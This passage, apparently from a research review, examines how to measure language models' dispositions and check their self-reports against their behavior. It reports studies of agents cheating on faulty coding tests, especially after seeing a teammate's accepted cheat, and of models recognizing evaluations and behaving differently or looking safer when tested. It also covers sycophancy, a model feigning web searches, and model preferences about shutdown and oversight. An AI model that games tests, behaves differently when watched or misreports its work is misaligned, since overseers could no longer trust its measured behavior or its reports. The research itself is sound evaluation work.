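Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the same benchmarks in two ways. The older method used rigid rules, such as comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the options on a multiple-choice test, without reading a written answer. The other method had a second language model judge whether the written answer matched the correct one. On a science exam, Gemma-2's accuracy under the rigid method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the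 judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

Human raters confirmed that the judge was reliable, but they also found some remaining sensitivity to the template. For 27% of the questions they checked, at least one of the 12 templates changed the verdict on whether the answer was correct. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the share was 48%.

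The reply from Hua and colleagues applies only partly to dispositions. A rigid scorer can misread a hedged recommendation or a polite refusal, and a judge that scores answers by their meaning would help. But Satla and Nagaraj counted only answers that named exactly one permitted label, so better scoring would not remove the habits of the Cohere model and Grok 3. Hua and colleagues also used only questions with correct answers. A model can give the same answer under many wordings because it knows the answer, but it has nothing comparable to rely on when a question is about a weak preference.

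Messing's results are consistent with wording having little effect when the task has a clear answer. On MMLU, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording contributed 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average. When language models judged the safety of responses, wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%, compared with 43.8% for the choice of judge. Differences in how wording affected each judge contributed another 12.4%. A researcher who uses a judge to score dispositions may therefore gain more from adding a second judge than from adding another paraphrase.

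### Reversed items and response bias

Paraphrasing and repeating each statement in a questionnaire do not correct for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for this effect in people. Lin describes models that agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. If a questionnaire contains only statements such as "I worry about things", a habit of agreeing looks like anxiety. Reverse-keyed statements, such as "I keep my cool", distinguish the two because an anxious respondent should disagree with them.

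Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this idea as an equation. If $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, a respondent's answer to one item is

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

where $\theta$ is the respondent's trait, $b$ is the response bias, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and $k$ is $+1$ for ordinary items and $-1$ for reversed ones. Reversing an item reverses the effect of the trait but not that of the bias. The trait and the bias therefore follow from the average answers to ordinary items, $\bar R_f$, and reversed items, $\bar R_r$:

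$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{\bar R_f - \bar R_r}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{\bar R_f + \bar R_r}{2} - m$$

Suppose a model answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and averages 4.2 on statements about worrying and 3.6 on statements about staying calm. Its trait score is 3.3, close to neutral, and its bias is 0.9 toward the high end. A researcher who used only the statements about worrying would report a score of 4.2 and describe the model as anxious.

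Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People who scored high on the ordinary items for a trait generally scored low on the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 across five traits. For the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. The share of variation between respondents that comes from bias is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is this correlation. That gives 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people.

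These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't show that a model has no traits. If all 56 models had the same level of a trait, response bias would account for all the systematic variation between them, however firmly each model held the trait. The models' estimated traits did cluster near the middle of the scale. But the result does undermine any test that ranks models by questionnaire score and checks whether the higher-scoring ones show more of a behavior, because the ranking would mostly reflect how the models use the scale.

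The same problem affects choices between options. Suppose a task always lists the risky gamble as option B. A model that favors B will look risk-seeking, and if the self-report question also lists "risk-seeking" as option B, its self-report will seem accurate. The match would come from the model's preference for B rather than any knowledge of its own risk-taking. Researchers can prevent this by varying the position of the risky option in the task and, independently, the position of the matching answer in the self-report.

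Meyer and colleagues examined 29 tests, some of them questionnaires and the others behavioral tasks like these. The models' answers seemed more consistent on tests with fewer reversed items, and the correlation between the share of reversed items and consistency was −0.95. On tests with few or no reversed items, a standard measure of consistency reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced tests, it was near zero. High consistency is therefore weak evidence of a disposition unless the test is balanced.

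Reversing the response scale for every item did not solve the problem, because a habit of choosing one end still pushed all the answers in the same direction. Reversing it for half of the items might work, but Meyer and colleagues did not test this. They also tested mostly open models, half of them with 7.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) or fewer. The ten proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23, about half the open models' 0.48 but still higher than the average person's 0.09.

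### Leaving room to abstain

When a question allows only two answers, a strong preference and a slight one can produce the same choice. The model may also have no preference, or one that depends on details the question leaves out. Repeated sampling can help distinguish some of these cases, since an indifferent model may split its choices evenly. But an indifferent model may instead favor an option because of its position in the list, and an even split can also come from a preference that depends on the missing details.

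Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much the option to abstain affects the match between what models say they value and what they choose. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and creativity. For stated preferences, they asked which of two values should take priority. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions that support different values. They ranked the values by each method and correlated the two rankings, under three conditions:

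- **Forced choices in both tasks.** The correlation varied widely between models, and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B.
- **Neutral answers allowed only for stated preferences.** The models could also answer that the values were equal or that it depended. The correlation rose for most models, and reached about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B.
- **Neutral answers allowed in both tasks.** The correlation fell to near zero or below for many models.

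Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, which helps explain the rise in the second condition. Suppose a model has a real preference in 40 of 100 pairs of values, and its statements match its choices in 90% of those. In the other 60 pairs it has no preference, so its forced answers match by chance half the time. The overall match is 66%. If the model can abstain on those 60 pairs, the match among the remaining ones is 90%, with no change in the model. The higher figure fairly describes the preferences the model states, but it covers only 40% of the pairs. The new questions may also have contributed to the rise if the forced-choice baseline kept the wording of the earlier protocol it followed.

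The third condition left too little evidence to test some of the models' statements, so the drop in correlation, even to near zero, doesn't show that those statements were false. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the questions about stated preferences, and some did so for almost every dilemma. Once the researchers removed those answers, some rankings depended on very few choices.

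Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the model's choices closer to the ranking, and for Claude models the match got worse. The lack of a reminder of their stated priorities therefore probably does not fully explain the original mismatch.

A model may give a neutral answer even when it has a preference. Slama and colleagues found that models refused to give donation advice more often for organizations they had rated lower, so discarding refusals would have removed some of the evidence of their preferences. Post-training may also teach a model to reply "it depends" to any moral question. Other models abstain too little. When *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* offered "none of the above" in selection problems that had no solution, three models chose it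 56% to 61% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it only 3% of the time.

How often a model abstains can itself be a stable disposition. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires and recorded an item as unanswered if five attempts produced no valid answer. Overall, 13.3% of items went unanswered, ranging from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Models often left items about extraversion unanswered, but rarely those about dominance or cruelty. A classifier given only the pattern of unanswered items identified the model 67% to 78% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The shares of unanswered items understate the models' tendency to abstain, because a single valid answer after four refusals counted as an answer.

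Shao and colleagues also found that repeated runs with the same prompt agreed closely, while a reworded prompt shifted both the scores and the share of unanswered items for some models. They ran the second prompt about two months after the first, so unannounced updates to the models may have contributed to these shifts.

Researchers can learn more by asking each question both with and without a neutral option. For example, if a model can abstain, it might pick one option 30% of the time, pick the other 10% of the time, and abstain otherwise. If it had to choose, it could pick the first option anywhere from 30% to 90% of the time, depending on how the abstentions split. If the forced version yields 50%, the model takes a side in only 40% of cases when it can abstain, and is roughly balanced when it can't. An accurate self-report would have to mention both facts, and a researcher who used only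 one version could check only one of them.

### Generalizability theory

The controls so far change one feature at a time, but researchers also need to know how much these features matter together. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972, provides a way to measure this. Researchers first decide what the scores should distinguish, such as the preferences of different models. They then list the conditions, called facets, that could reasonably have been different, such as which instrument was used or which repeat produced the score. They collect scores for every combination of conditions and split the total variance into components.

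Suppose several models rate shutdown and free time through several instruments. If every model rates free time above shutdown on every instrument, that gap adds to the outcome component. If one instrument widens the gap for all the models, the increase adds to the instrument-by-outcome component. If one model shows a wider gap than the other models on every instrument, the difference adds to the model-by-outcome component, which is the part of a preference that is specific to the model and independent of the instrument. If that model's gap is wider on only one instrument, the difference adds to the model-by-instrument-by-outcome component. Differences between identical repeats make up the rest.

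Researchers can use these components to calculate a generalizability coefficient, $G$, the share of variation in measured scores that a new sample of instruments and repeats would reproduce. They can also predict how $G$ would change with more instruments or repeats.

In Kishore's simulated example, language models grade short texts by learners of English. Repeated grades from the same model and prompt have an agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but this agreement doesn't reveal errors that all the repeats share. $G$ for a single grade is only 0.74 if other prompts and other grading models would have been equally acceptable. Asking the same model five times with the same prompt raises $G$ to 0.78, while four grades from two models with two prompts each raise it to 0.88.

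### The same preferences measured with five instruments

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) used this theory to study preferences relevant to the welfare of AI systems. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, human oversight, repetitive work, criticism and memory across conversations. Earlier studies had reached different conclusions, but they also used different models, outcomes and instruments. Hung kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the instrument.

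In one of the five instruments, the model chose between two described states, and in another it predicted such a choice. Two were ramps, in which the model could collect points by picking an option that also had a downside. The downside grew in steps, described with numbers in one ramp and words in the other, and the score was the level at which the model stopped. In the fifth instrument, the model gave an exchange rate between two outcomes. Hung ran every combination of model, outcome and instrument five times at a temperature of 1. The two choice instruments produced Thurstonian utilities, the kind that Mazeika and colleagues estimated. Because the five kinds of score were in different units, Hung standardized them within each combination of model and instrument before splitting the variance.

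The method requires a score for every combination, and three models were missing some. Hung therefore calculated the components from the other five: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
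| Repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The two components that distinguish one model's preferences from another's are 0.0279, which is independent of the instrument, and 0.1963, which depends on it. The instrument-dependent share is

$$\frac{0.1963}{0.1963 + 0.0279} = 87.6\%$$

Noise alone would make this share greater than zero, so Hung estimated its effect by simulating 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed set of preferences and the instruments had no effect on them. The simulated share averaged 27.8%, was below 36.5% in 95% of the studies, and never exceeded 44.2%. When Hung repeated the real analysis without one instrument, without one model, or without four outcomes that fitted one of the ramps badly, the share stayed between 77.7% and 93.4%.

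For $i$ instruments with $r$ repeats each, the generalizability coefficient is

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{i} + \dfrac{0.3279}{ir}}$$

More repeats reduce only the last term, while more instruments reduce both of the last two.

| Instruments | Repeats of each | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.81 |

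With one instrument, $G$ can't exceed 0.12 even with unlimited repeats. Asking one kind of question thousands of times can therefore measure a model's answers very precisely but give almost no indication of how the model would differ from others on another kind. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments with five repeats each.

When Hung analyzed each outcome separately, some had coefficients well above this average. For human oversight, $G$ was 0.894 with five instruments and five repeats, so the models' differences in willingness to accept oversight were much the same whichever instrument Hung used. The next highest coefficients were 0.769 for criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model. The coefficient for human oversight may be somewhat too high, because it was the highest of 15 estimates and each came from only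 five models. It also depends on averaging, since the same components give a coefficient of only 0.36 with one instrument and one repeat.

$G$ was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory across conversations. The models may still have cared about these outcomes. If they all disliked weight deletion equally, for example, no instrument could find a stable difference between them.

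The distinction matters for self-reports because a model's report of its own ranking includes preferences that other models share. If the outcome component also counts as signal, and the instrument-by-outcome component as error, Hung's figures give a coefficient of 0.65 for five instruments and five repeats. A model's whole ranking is therefore more stable across instruments than the part that is distinctive to that model. But a model might be able to predict the shared part from general knowledge about AI assistants.

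### How far Hung's result extends

The three models that Hung dropped were Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Research's Hermes. Claude gave usable answers to only 63.3% of the questions and refused 18.4%. Every usable exchange rate it gave was exactly zero. The results therefore describe models that nearly always comply with such questions, and models that tend to refuse may have different preferences.

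Llama and Hermes share the same base weights and differ only in post-training, so Hung included them to test where preferences come from. Their rankings of the 15 outcomes had a correlation of 0.05, while Llama's correlation with the unrelated DeepSeek model was 0.60. This difference could mean that post-training determines the preferences, but it could also mean that Hermes's ranking is mostly noise, since only 37.1% of its answers were usable and its correlation with every other model was 0.26 or lower. The analysis behind the 87.6% figure also doesn't include this pair.

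Five models is a small sample for estimating how much models differ. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which also used five models but varied safety benchmarks and the software around the models, obtained a $G$ of 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Hung's simulations suggest that the instruments had an effect, but 38 is still only a rough estimate of how many instruments a study needs.

Standardizing the scores also gives every model the same average and spread on each instrument. The analysis therefore cannot detect whether one model is more willing than the others to accept all 15 outcomes, or has stronger preferences throughout. It measures only which outcomes a model ranks above others.

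The instruments may also have measured different things. Averaged over all eight models, the rankings from the two ramps correlated at 0.86, and those from the direct choice and the predicted choice correlated at 0.99. The direct choice correlated with the ramps at only 0.01 and −0.29. The negative value might come from a scoring error in the ramp with verbal steps, as Hung acknowledges, though leaving out any one instrument did not change the main conclusion. A direct choice tests which of two states a model favors, while a ramp tests how much it will sacrifice for points. A model could consistently favor free time over repetitive work and still give up free time for points. Part of the 87.6% would then reflect real differences between two kinds of preference, and an average over 38 instruments would not describe either kind.

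Whether the instrument-dependent part counts as error therefore depends on the claim being tested. By Hung's figures, five repeats with one instrument give a coefficient of about 0.77 if the claim concerns only that instrument, and 0.10 if it concerns preferences in general. A self-report such as "if you asked me to choose between these two, I would pick the first" needs only the narrower measurement. "I care more about free time than about interesting work" is a broader claim, and forced choices alone test only part of it.

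The correlation of 0.99 between predicted and direct choices is an example of the narrower kind. In one instrument, the model is asked to predict what it will choose in the other. The two questions have nearly the same content and format, so whatever produces the choice, including a preference for a label or a position, could also produce the prediction. The correlation is therefore not strong evidence that the model's self-reports are accurate. Hung planned but did not build an instrument in which choices would have consequences within a task, so comparisons among the five instruments are all between one kind of stated preference and another.

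## Testing whether the tendency holds across settings

Researchers can average over option order or question wording because neither gives a model a reason to act differently, but a change in the situation may. Suppose a model's answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the user objects. If the user is a specialist who objects to 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the chance that the answer is right drops to 31%, and the model should reconsider. If the user instead objects to right and wrong answers equally often, the chance stays at 80%, and the model has no reason to change its answer. A model that yields only to the specialist is behaving sensibly, and averaging over the two users would hide the difference in its behavior.

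### Conditional dispositions

A disposition is conditional if its strength depends on the setting. For example, a model might give up a correct answer in 5% of trials when the user is a stranger and in 65% when the user claims to be an expert. If researchers run equally many trials of each kind, the average is 35%. A self-report of "about a third of the time" would match that average but mislead both kinds of user. The average alone also can't distinguish this model from one that gives up correct answers 35% of the time with everyone.

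The average depends on the mix of users as well as the mix of questions. It is 11% if one user in ten claims to be an expert and 59% if nine in ten do.

Statistics can show that a rate differs between settings, but whether researchers should average over the difference depends on what the self-report is for. A hospital that uses the model would want to know that it defers to claimed credentials, but wouldn't need a separate rate for every way of asking "are you sure?". Other changes are harder to classify because they alter both the real situation and the format of the question.

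### Scaffolds

Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, the software and prompts wrapped around it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer, which the first copy may revise once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results. The questions came from four benchmarks on social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy, and produced 60,112 scored responses.

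The overall share of safe responses was 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The effect of map-reduce on sycophancy varied by model. The share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 percentage points for Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. The average change was a rise of only 0.4 points, which does not describe the effect on either model.

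Part of the effect of map-reduce probably comes from format. The sycophancy questions are multiple-choice, and when a model splits such a question into parts, the parts usually leave out the answer options. In a separate comparison of matched sycophancy questions, 33.7% of answers were non-sycophantic in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in free text, though the two forms needed different scoring methods, which may explain some of the gap. GPT-5.2 scored best on the multiple-choice version and Opus 4.6 on the free-text version. An auditor measuring how a map-reduce product behaves should count the whole change, whatever its cause. But because format probably explains part of the change, it is weaker evidence that the scaffold alters a model's willingness to flatter users.

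*Safety Under Scaffolding* attributes 0.5% of the variance in outcomes to the choice of scaffold and 15.1% to the choice of benchmark. A small share of variance can still reflect a sizable difference in safety rates, because single responses vary so much. Each response is either safe or unsafe, and about 74% are safe, so the variance of single responses is $0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.19$. The variance among the four overall rates above is about 0.0009, roughly 0.5% of 0.19, even though one rate is seven points lower than the others. The 0.5% also leaves out effects that cancel between models, such as those for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4.

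The study's generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. It estimates how well differences between models' overall safety scores would carry over to other scaffolds and benchmarks. At 0, the scores would contain no stable information about which models are safer, and at 0.879 they would be reliable enough for most purposes. This analysis used only five models because the wrong version of Gemini had answered the sycophancy questions. Other reasonable analyses gave coefficients of 0.00, 0.37 and 0.58, also with wide intervals.

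Asking the same five models more questions would not settle the coefficient's value, because it depends on how much models differ from one another, and five models provide little evidence of that. Even if researchers knew each model's true score exactly, and scores across models were normally distributed, the 95% interval for the variance between models would run from 0.36 to 8.3 times the observed variance. The published interval comes from repeatedly drawing five models at random, with replacement, from the same five, so a draw contains only 3.4 different models on average.

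The coefficient also describes a composite of four different behaviors. The largest source of variance was differences in how models ranked across benchmarks, which would happen if one model were reliably unbiased but sycophantic and another were reliably biased but not sycophantic. The low coefficient is therefore a reason to doubt a self-report such as "I am safer than most models", but it doesn't show that any one disposition is unstable.

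### Self-reports in the same conversation and in a separate one

The conversation is also part of the setting. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether self-reports predict behavior better when both occur in one conversation. They tested 11 models for four tendencies: risk-taking with a card game, sycophancy with a test of conformity to others' opinions, honesty with a test of how models state and update their confidence, and implicit bias with a word-sorting test.

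They used two kinds of questionnaire. One measured the Big Five, the broad personality traits that psychologists use most, with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The other followed the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts an action from a person's attitudes and intentions toward that action. Its statements are much narrower, such as one about intending to flip cards carefully in this card game. In people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behavior, while specific intentions correlate at about 0.47.

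The researchers tested each model on each task under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version, then correlated its self-reports with its behavior across them. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing about behavior, with correlations of at most 0.07 on the first three tasks. The table gives the results for the specific questionnaire. For the last column, the prompt also told the model to play one of 30 characters.

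| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | no clear change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

The result for sycophancy shows why agreement within one conversation is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The model's questionnaire answers are part of the text it continues, so if it has just written that it intends to stand by its judgment, the most likely continuation is one in which it does. Suppose a model has no disposition either way, picks its questionnaire answer at random, and then acts on that answer 80% of the time. Its self-reports and behavior will correlate at 0.6 in the same conversation and at zero in separate ones. The self-report influences the behavior but doesn't describe any tendency the model had beforehand. Giving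 the questionnaire after the behavioral test doesn't help, because the model can then summarize what it just did.

Kocielnik and colleagues checked whether self-reports or behavior changed when they gave the questionnaire and the behavioral task in separate conversations instead of the same one. For sycophancy, self-reports from the two arrangements correlated at 0.59, but behavior correlated at −0.02, so the behavior had depended on the questionnaire being in view. For implicit bias, behavior correlated at 0.98, so it hardly changed. In both arrangements, stronger stated intentions to avoid bias predicted more stereotyped answers.

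Playing a character made the models' self-reports more stable across conversations but did not restore their match with behavior. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behavior in separate conversations, and playing a character weakened it in both. A company that gives its assistant a personality may get more consistent self-descriptions that are no better at predicting what the assistant does.

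These correlations show whether a model's self-report and behavior rise and fall together as the settings change, but not whether the model reports its usual level correctly. A model that yields 20% of the time in all 54 combinations and always reports 20% would be perfectly accurate, but researchers couldn't compute a correlation because neither number would vary. The results show that researchers should collect the self-report and the behavior in separate conversations. They also suggest that specific questions work better than broad ones, though specific questions may not be enough. Contreras found weak correlations even with statements written about behavior typical of language models, such as refusing too often or hedging.

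### What other agents have done

A model that works in a team also reads text that other agents wrote. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Of the agents that worked alone, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of those that had seen a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

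Unlike the lone agents, the team agents could see a teammate's cheat and were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that second piece of information to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated. A further experiment kept the team setting and changed the number of accepted cheats in the record from zero to one. With no accepted cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents and 9% of GPT-4.1 agents. A single accepted cheat raised these shares to 96% for Luna, 58% for Terra and 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

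An accepted cheat could encourage copying by signaling permission or by demonstrating how to cheat. When the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission seems to matter, but it doesn't explain all of the copying. Showing lone agents a working cheat without naming its source raised cheating only from 4 to 12 of 60, so the demonstration doesn't explain everything either. To the extent that the demonstration matters, lone agents rarely cheat partly because they don't think of a cheat that works, and a model that attributes its low rate to respect for the rules would be giving only part of the reason.

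The effect lasted mainly as long as the text stayed in view. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when given a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time. "I rarely cheat on tests" would therefore be roughly true of GPT-5.6 Luna when it works alone, but badly wrong when it works in a team where someone has already cheated successfully. The experiments don't show how common such teams are, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. All the tasks were also programming problems with a faulty test.

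### Evaluation awareness

Researchers can vary the users, scaffolds and teammates, but every setting is still part of a test. A model with evaluation awareness recognizes that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, the measured rate applies only to its behavior under evaluation, not to ordinary use.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested, "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". Suppose a model cheats 2% of the time when it treats a task as a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, researchers will measure a cheating rate of 2.1%, while the rate in real use is 9.6%. More samples would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate. A self-report of "about 2%" would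 also look accurate, and the model might give that answer because a question about its own behavior resembles a test.

How often this happens is hard to establish, because a model may be able to recognize a test without mentioning it, and may mention it without changing its behavior. Researchers usually measure recognition by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. The models had a 76% to 89% chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of commercial models compared, the newest did best.

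The result depends on the transcripts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from six groups of tests as tests, and 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Both studies asked the model directly, so they measure whether it can recognize a test, not whether it notices one during a task.

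Models mention tests much less often than they can recognize them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models questions from an honesty test. Depending on the model, 0.2% to 6.1% of the answers contained even a weak sign that the model took the question for a test. Yet the models' internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones well above chance, and this signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models made such remarks in under 5% of their reasoning traces in every condition.

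Explicit reasoning about being evaluated is more common in tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Williams and colleagues found it in 26.8% of GPT-5.2's responses to tests for scheming, where a model might secretly pursue its own goals, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 states awareness of being tested significantly more than the company's earlier models did. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant awareness that it does not always put into words. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

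Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. A FAR.AI talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes how Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Bharadwaj summarizes work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer than they are. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which mentioning a test had little effect on what reasoning models did.

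These results could all be correct, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a certain style of code more often in tests than in real use. When they resampled one model's reasoning until it no longer mentioned tests, the style was still 7 percentage points more common in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points. Experiments that remove only the remarks can therefore miss an effect of recognition. Because the researchers trained the models to show this difference, their results show that it can occur without any remark, but not how often it occurs natively.

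According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a model's awareness of being tested depends more on whether the task is plausible than on whether the scenario looks realistic. Adding realistic file names and email addresses may therefore do little to reduce awareness if nobody would ask an assistant to do the task. Awareness may also have little effect on some behaviors. In the coding audits of Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, the rate of cheating did not change significantly when the audits became much harder to tell from real use.

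### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to avoid artificial tests is to start from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. When GPT-5.2 wrote new replies in its own past conversations, it classified 5.1% of the results as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations. The method can therefore measure a model's behavior before release in nearly the setting where people will use it.

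The researchers used replays to forecast how often four models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave after release, then measured the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the outcomes. Across three of the releases, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish behavior that occurs once in 1,000 replies from behavior that occurs once in 100,000, but not to check whether a self-report of 2% is more accurate than one of 4%.

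One forecast was much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator and acted as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as using the replays, but the replays did better where the rates changed substantially.

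Replays are harder when the model uses tools, because a new model may run a command that the old one didn't, so there is no recorded result to return. Letting the model act on live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested the simulation by showing a judge model two coding sessions and asking which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code and similar aids, the judge chose it 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

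Outside researchers rarely have access to recent private conversations. They can replay WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. Any replay also has the same mix of users as its source. With few expert users, researchers could measure the overall rate of yielding precisely but would learn almost nothing about how the model treats experts.

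### Stating a result conditionally

A conditional result gives the rate in each relevant setting and the details that researchers held fixed. If the model in the earlier example had faced 200 independent trials in each setting, they could write: "In new conversations, without tools or a system prompt, the model gave up a correct answer in 5% of trials when the user was a stranger (95% interval 2% to 8%) and in 65% when the user claimed to be an expert (58% to 72%)." If the behavior never occurred in a setting, they should report an upper bound on the rate instead of zero.

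Researchers can then give an overall rate if they state its weights, as in "11% if one user in ten claims to be an expert". They should also name important settings they did not test, such as scaffolds or teams of agents. If they studied many settings as a sample of a larger class, they should report how much the rate varied between settings as well as the average. If the model could recognize a test, they should report how often it did and whether the rate of the behavior was different in replays of real conversations.

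The self-report question has to specify the same settings as the behavioral test. Suppose a model yields to strangers 5% of the time and to experts 65% of the time. If researchers ask about each group separately and the model answers 10% and 50%, its errors are 5 and 15 percentage points, and it correctly reports that it yields more to experts. If they ask only how often it yields to users, even an answer of 35%, the exact average, is off by 30 points in both settings.

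## Comparing base and post-trained checkpoints

To find out when in training a model began to behave a certain way, researchers run the same test on earlier checkpoints, such as the base model and any intermediate post-training checkpoints the developer has published. Testing only the released model, even in many settings, shows how it behaves but not when the behavior began.

Suppose a released model gives up 30% of its correct answers when a user objects. If its base model gives up 28% on the same test, the tendency probably dates from pretraining. If the base model gives up 5%, most of the tendency appeared during post-training. In both cases, the self-report "I give up about 30% of my correct answers when a user objects" is accurate, because it describes the released model. The base model's rate helps show where the tendency came from, but researchers can't use it as ground truth for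 the released model's self-reports.

The comparison can still test a self-report about where a disposition came from. If the assistant says that its training as an assistant made it agreeable, a rate of 5% in the base checkpoint supports the claim, while 28% counts against it.

### Finding the right base model

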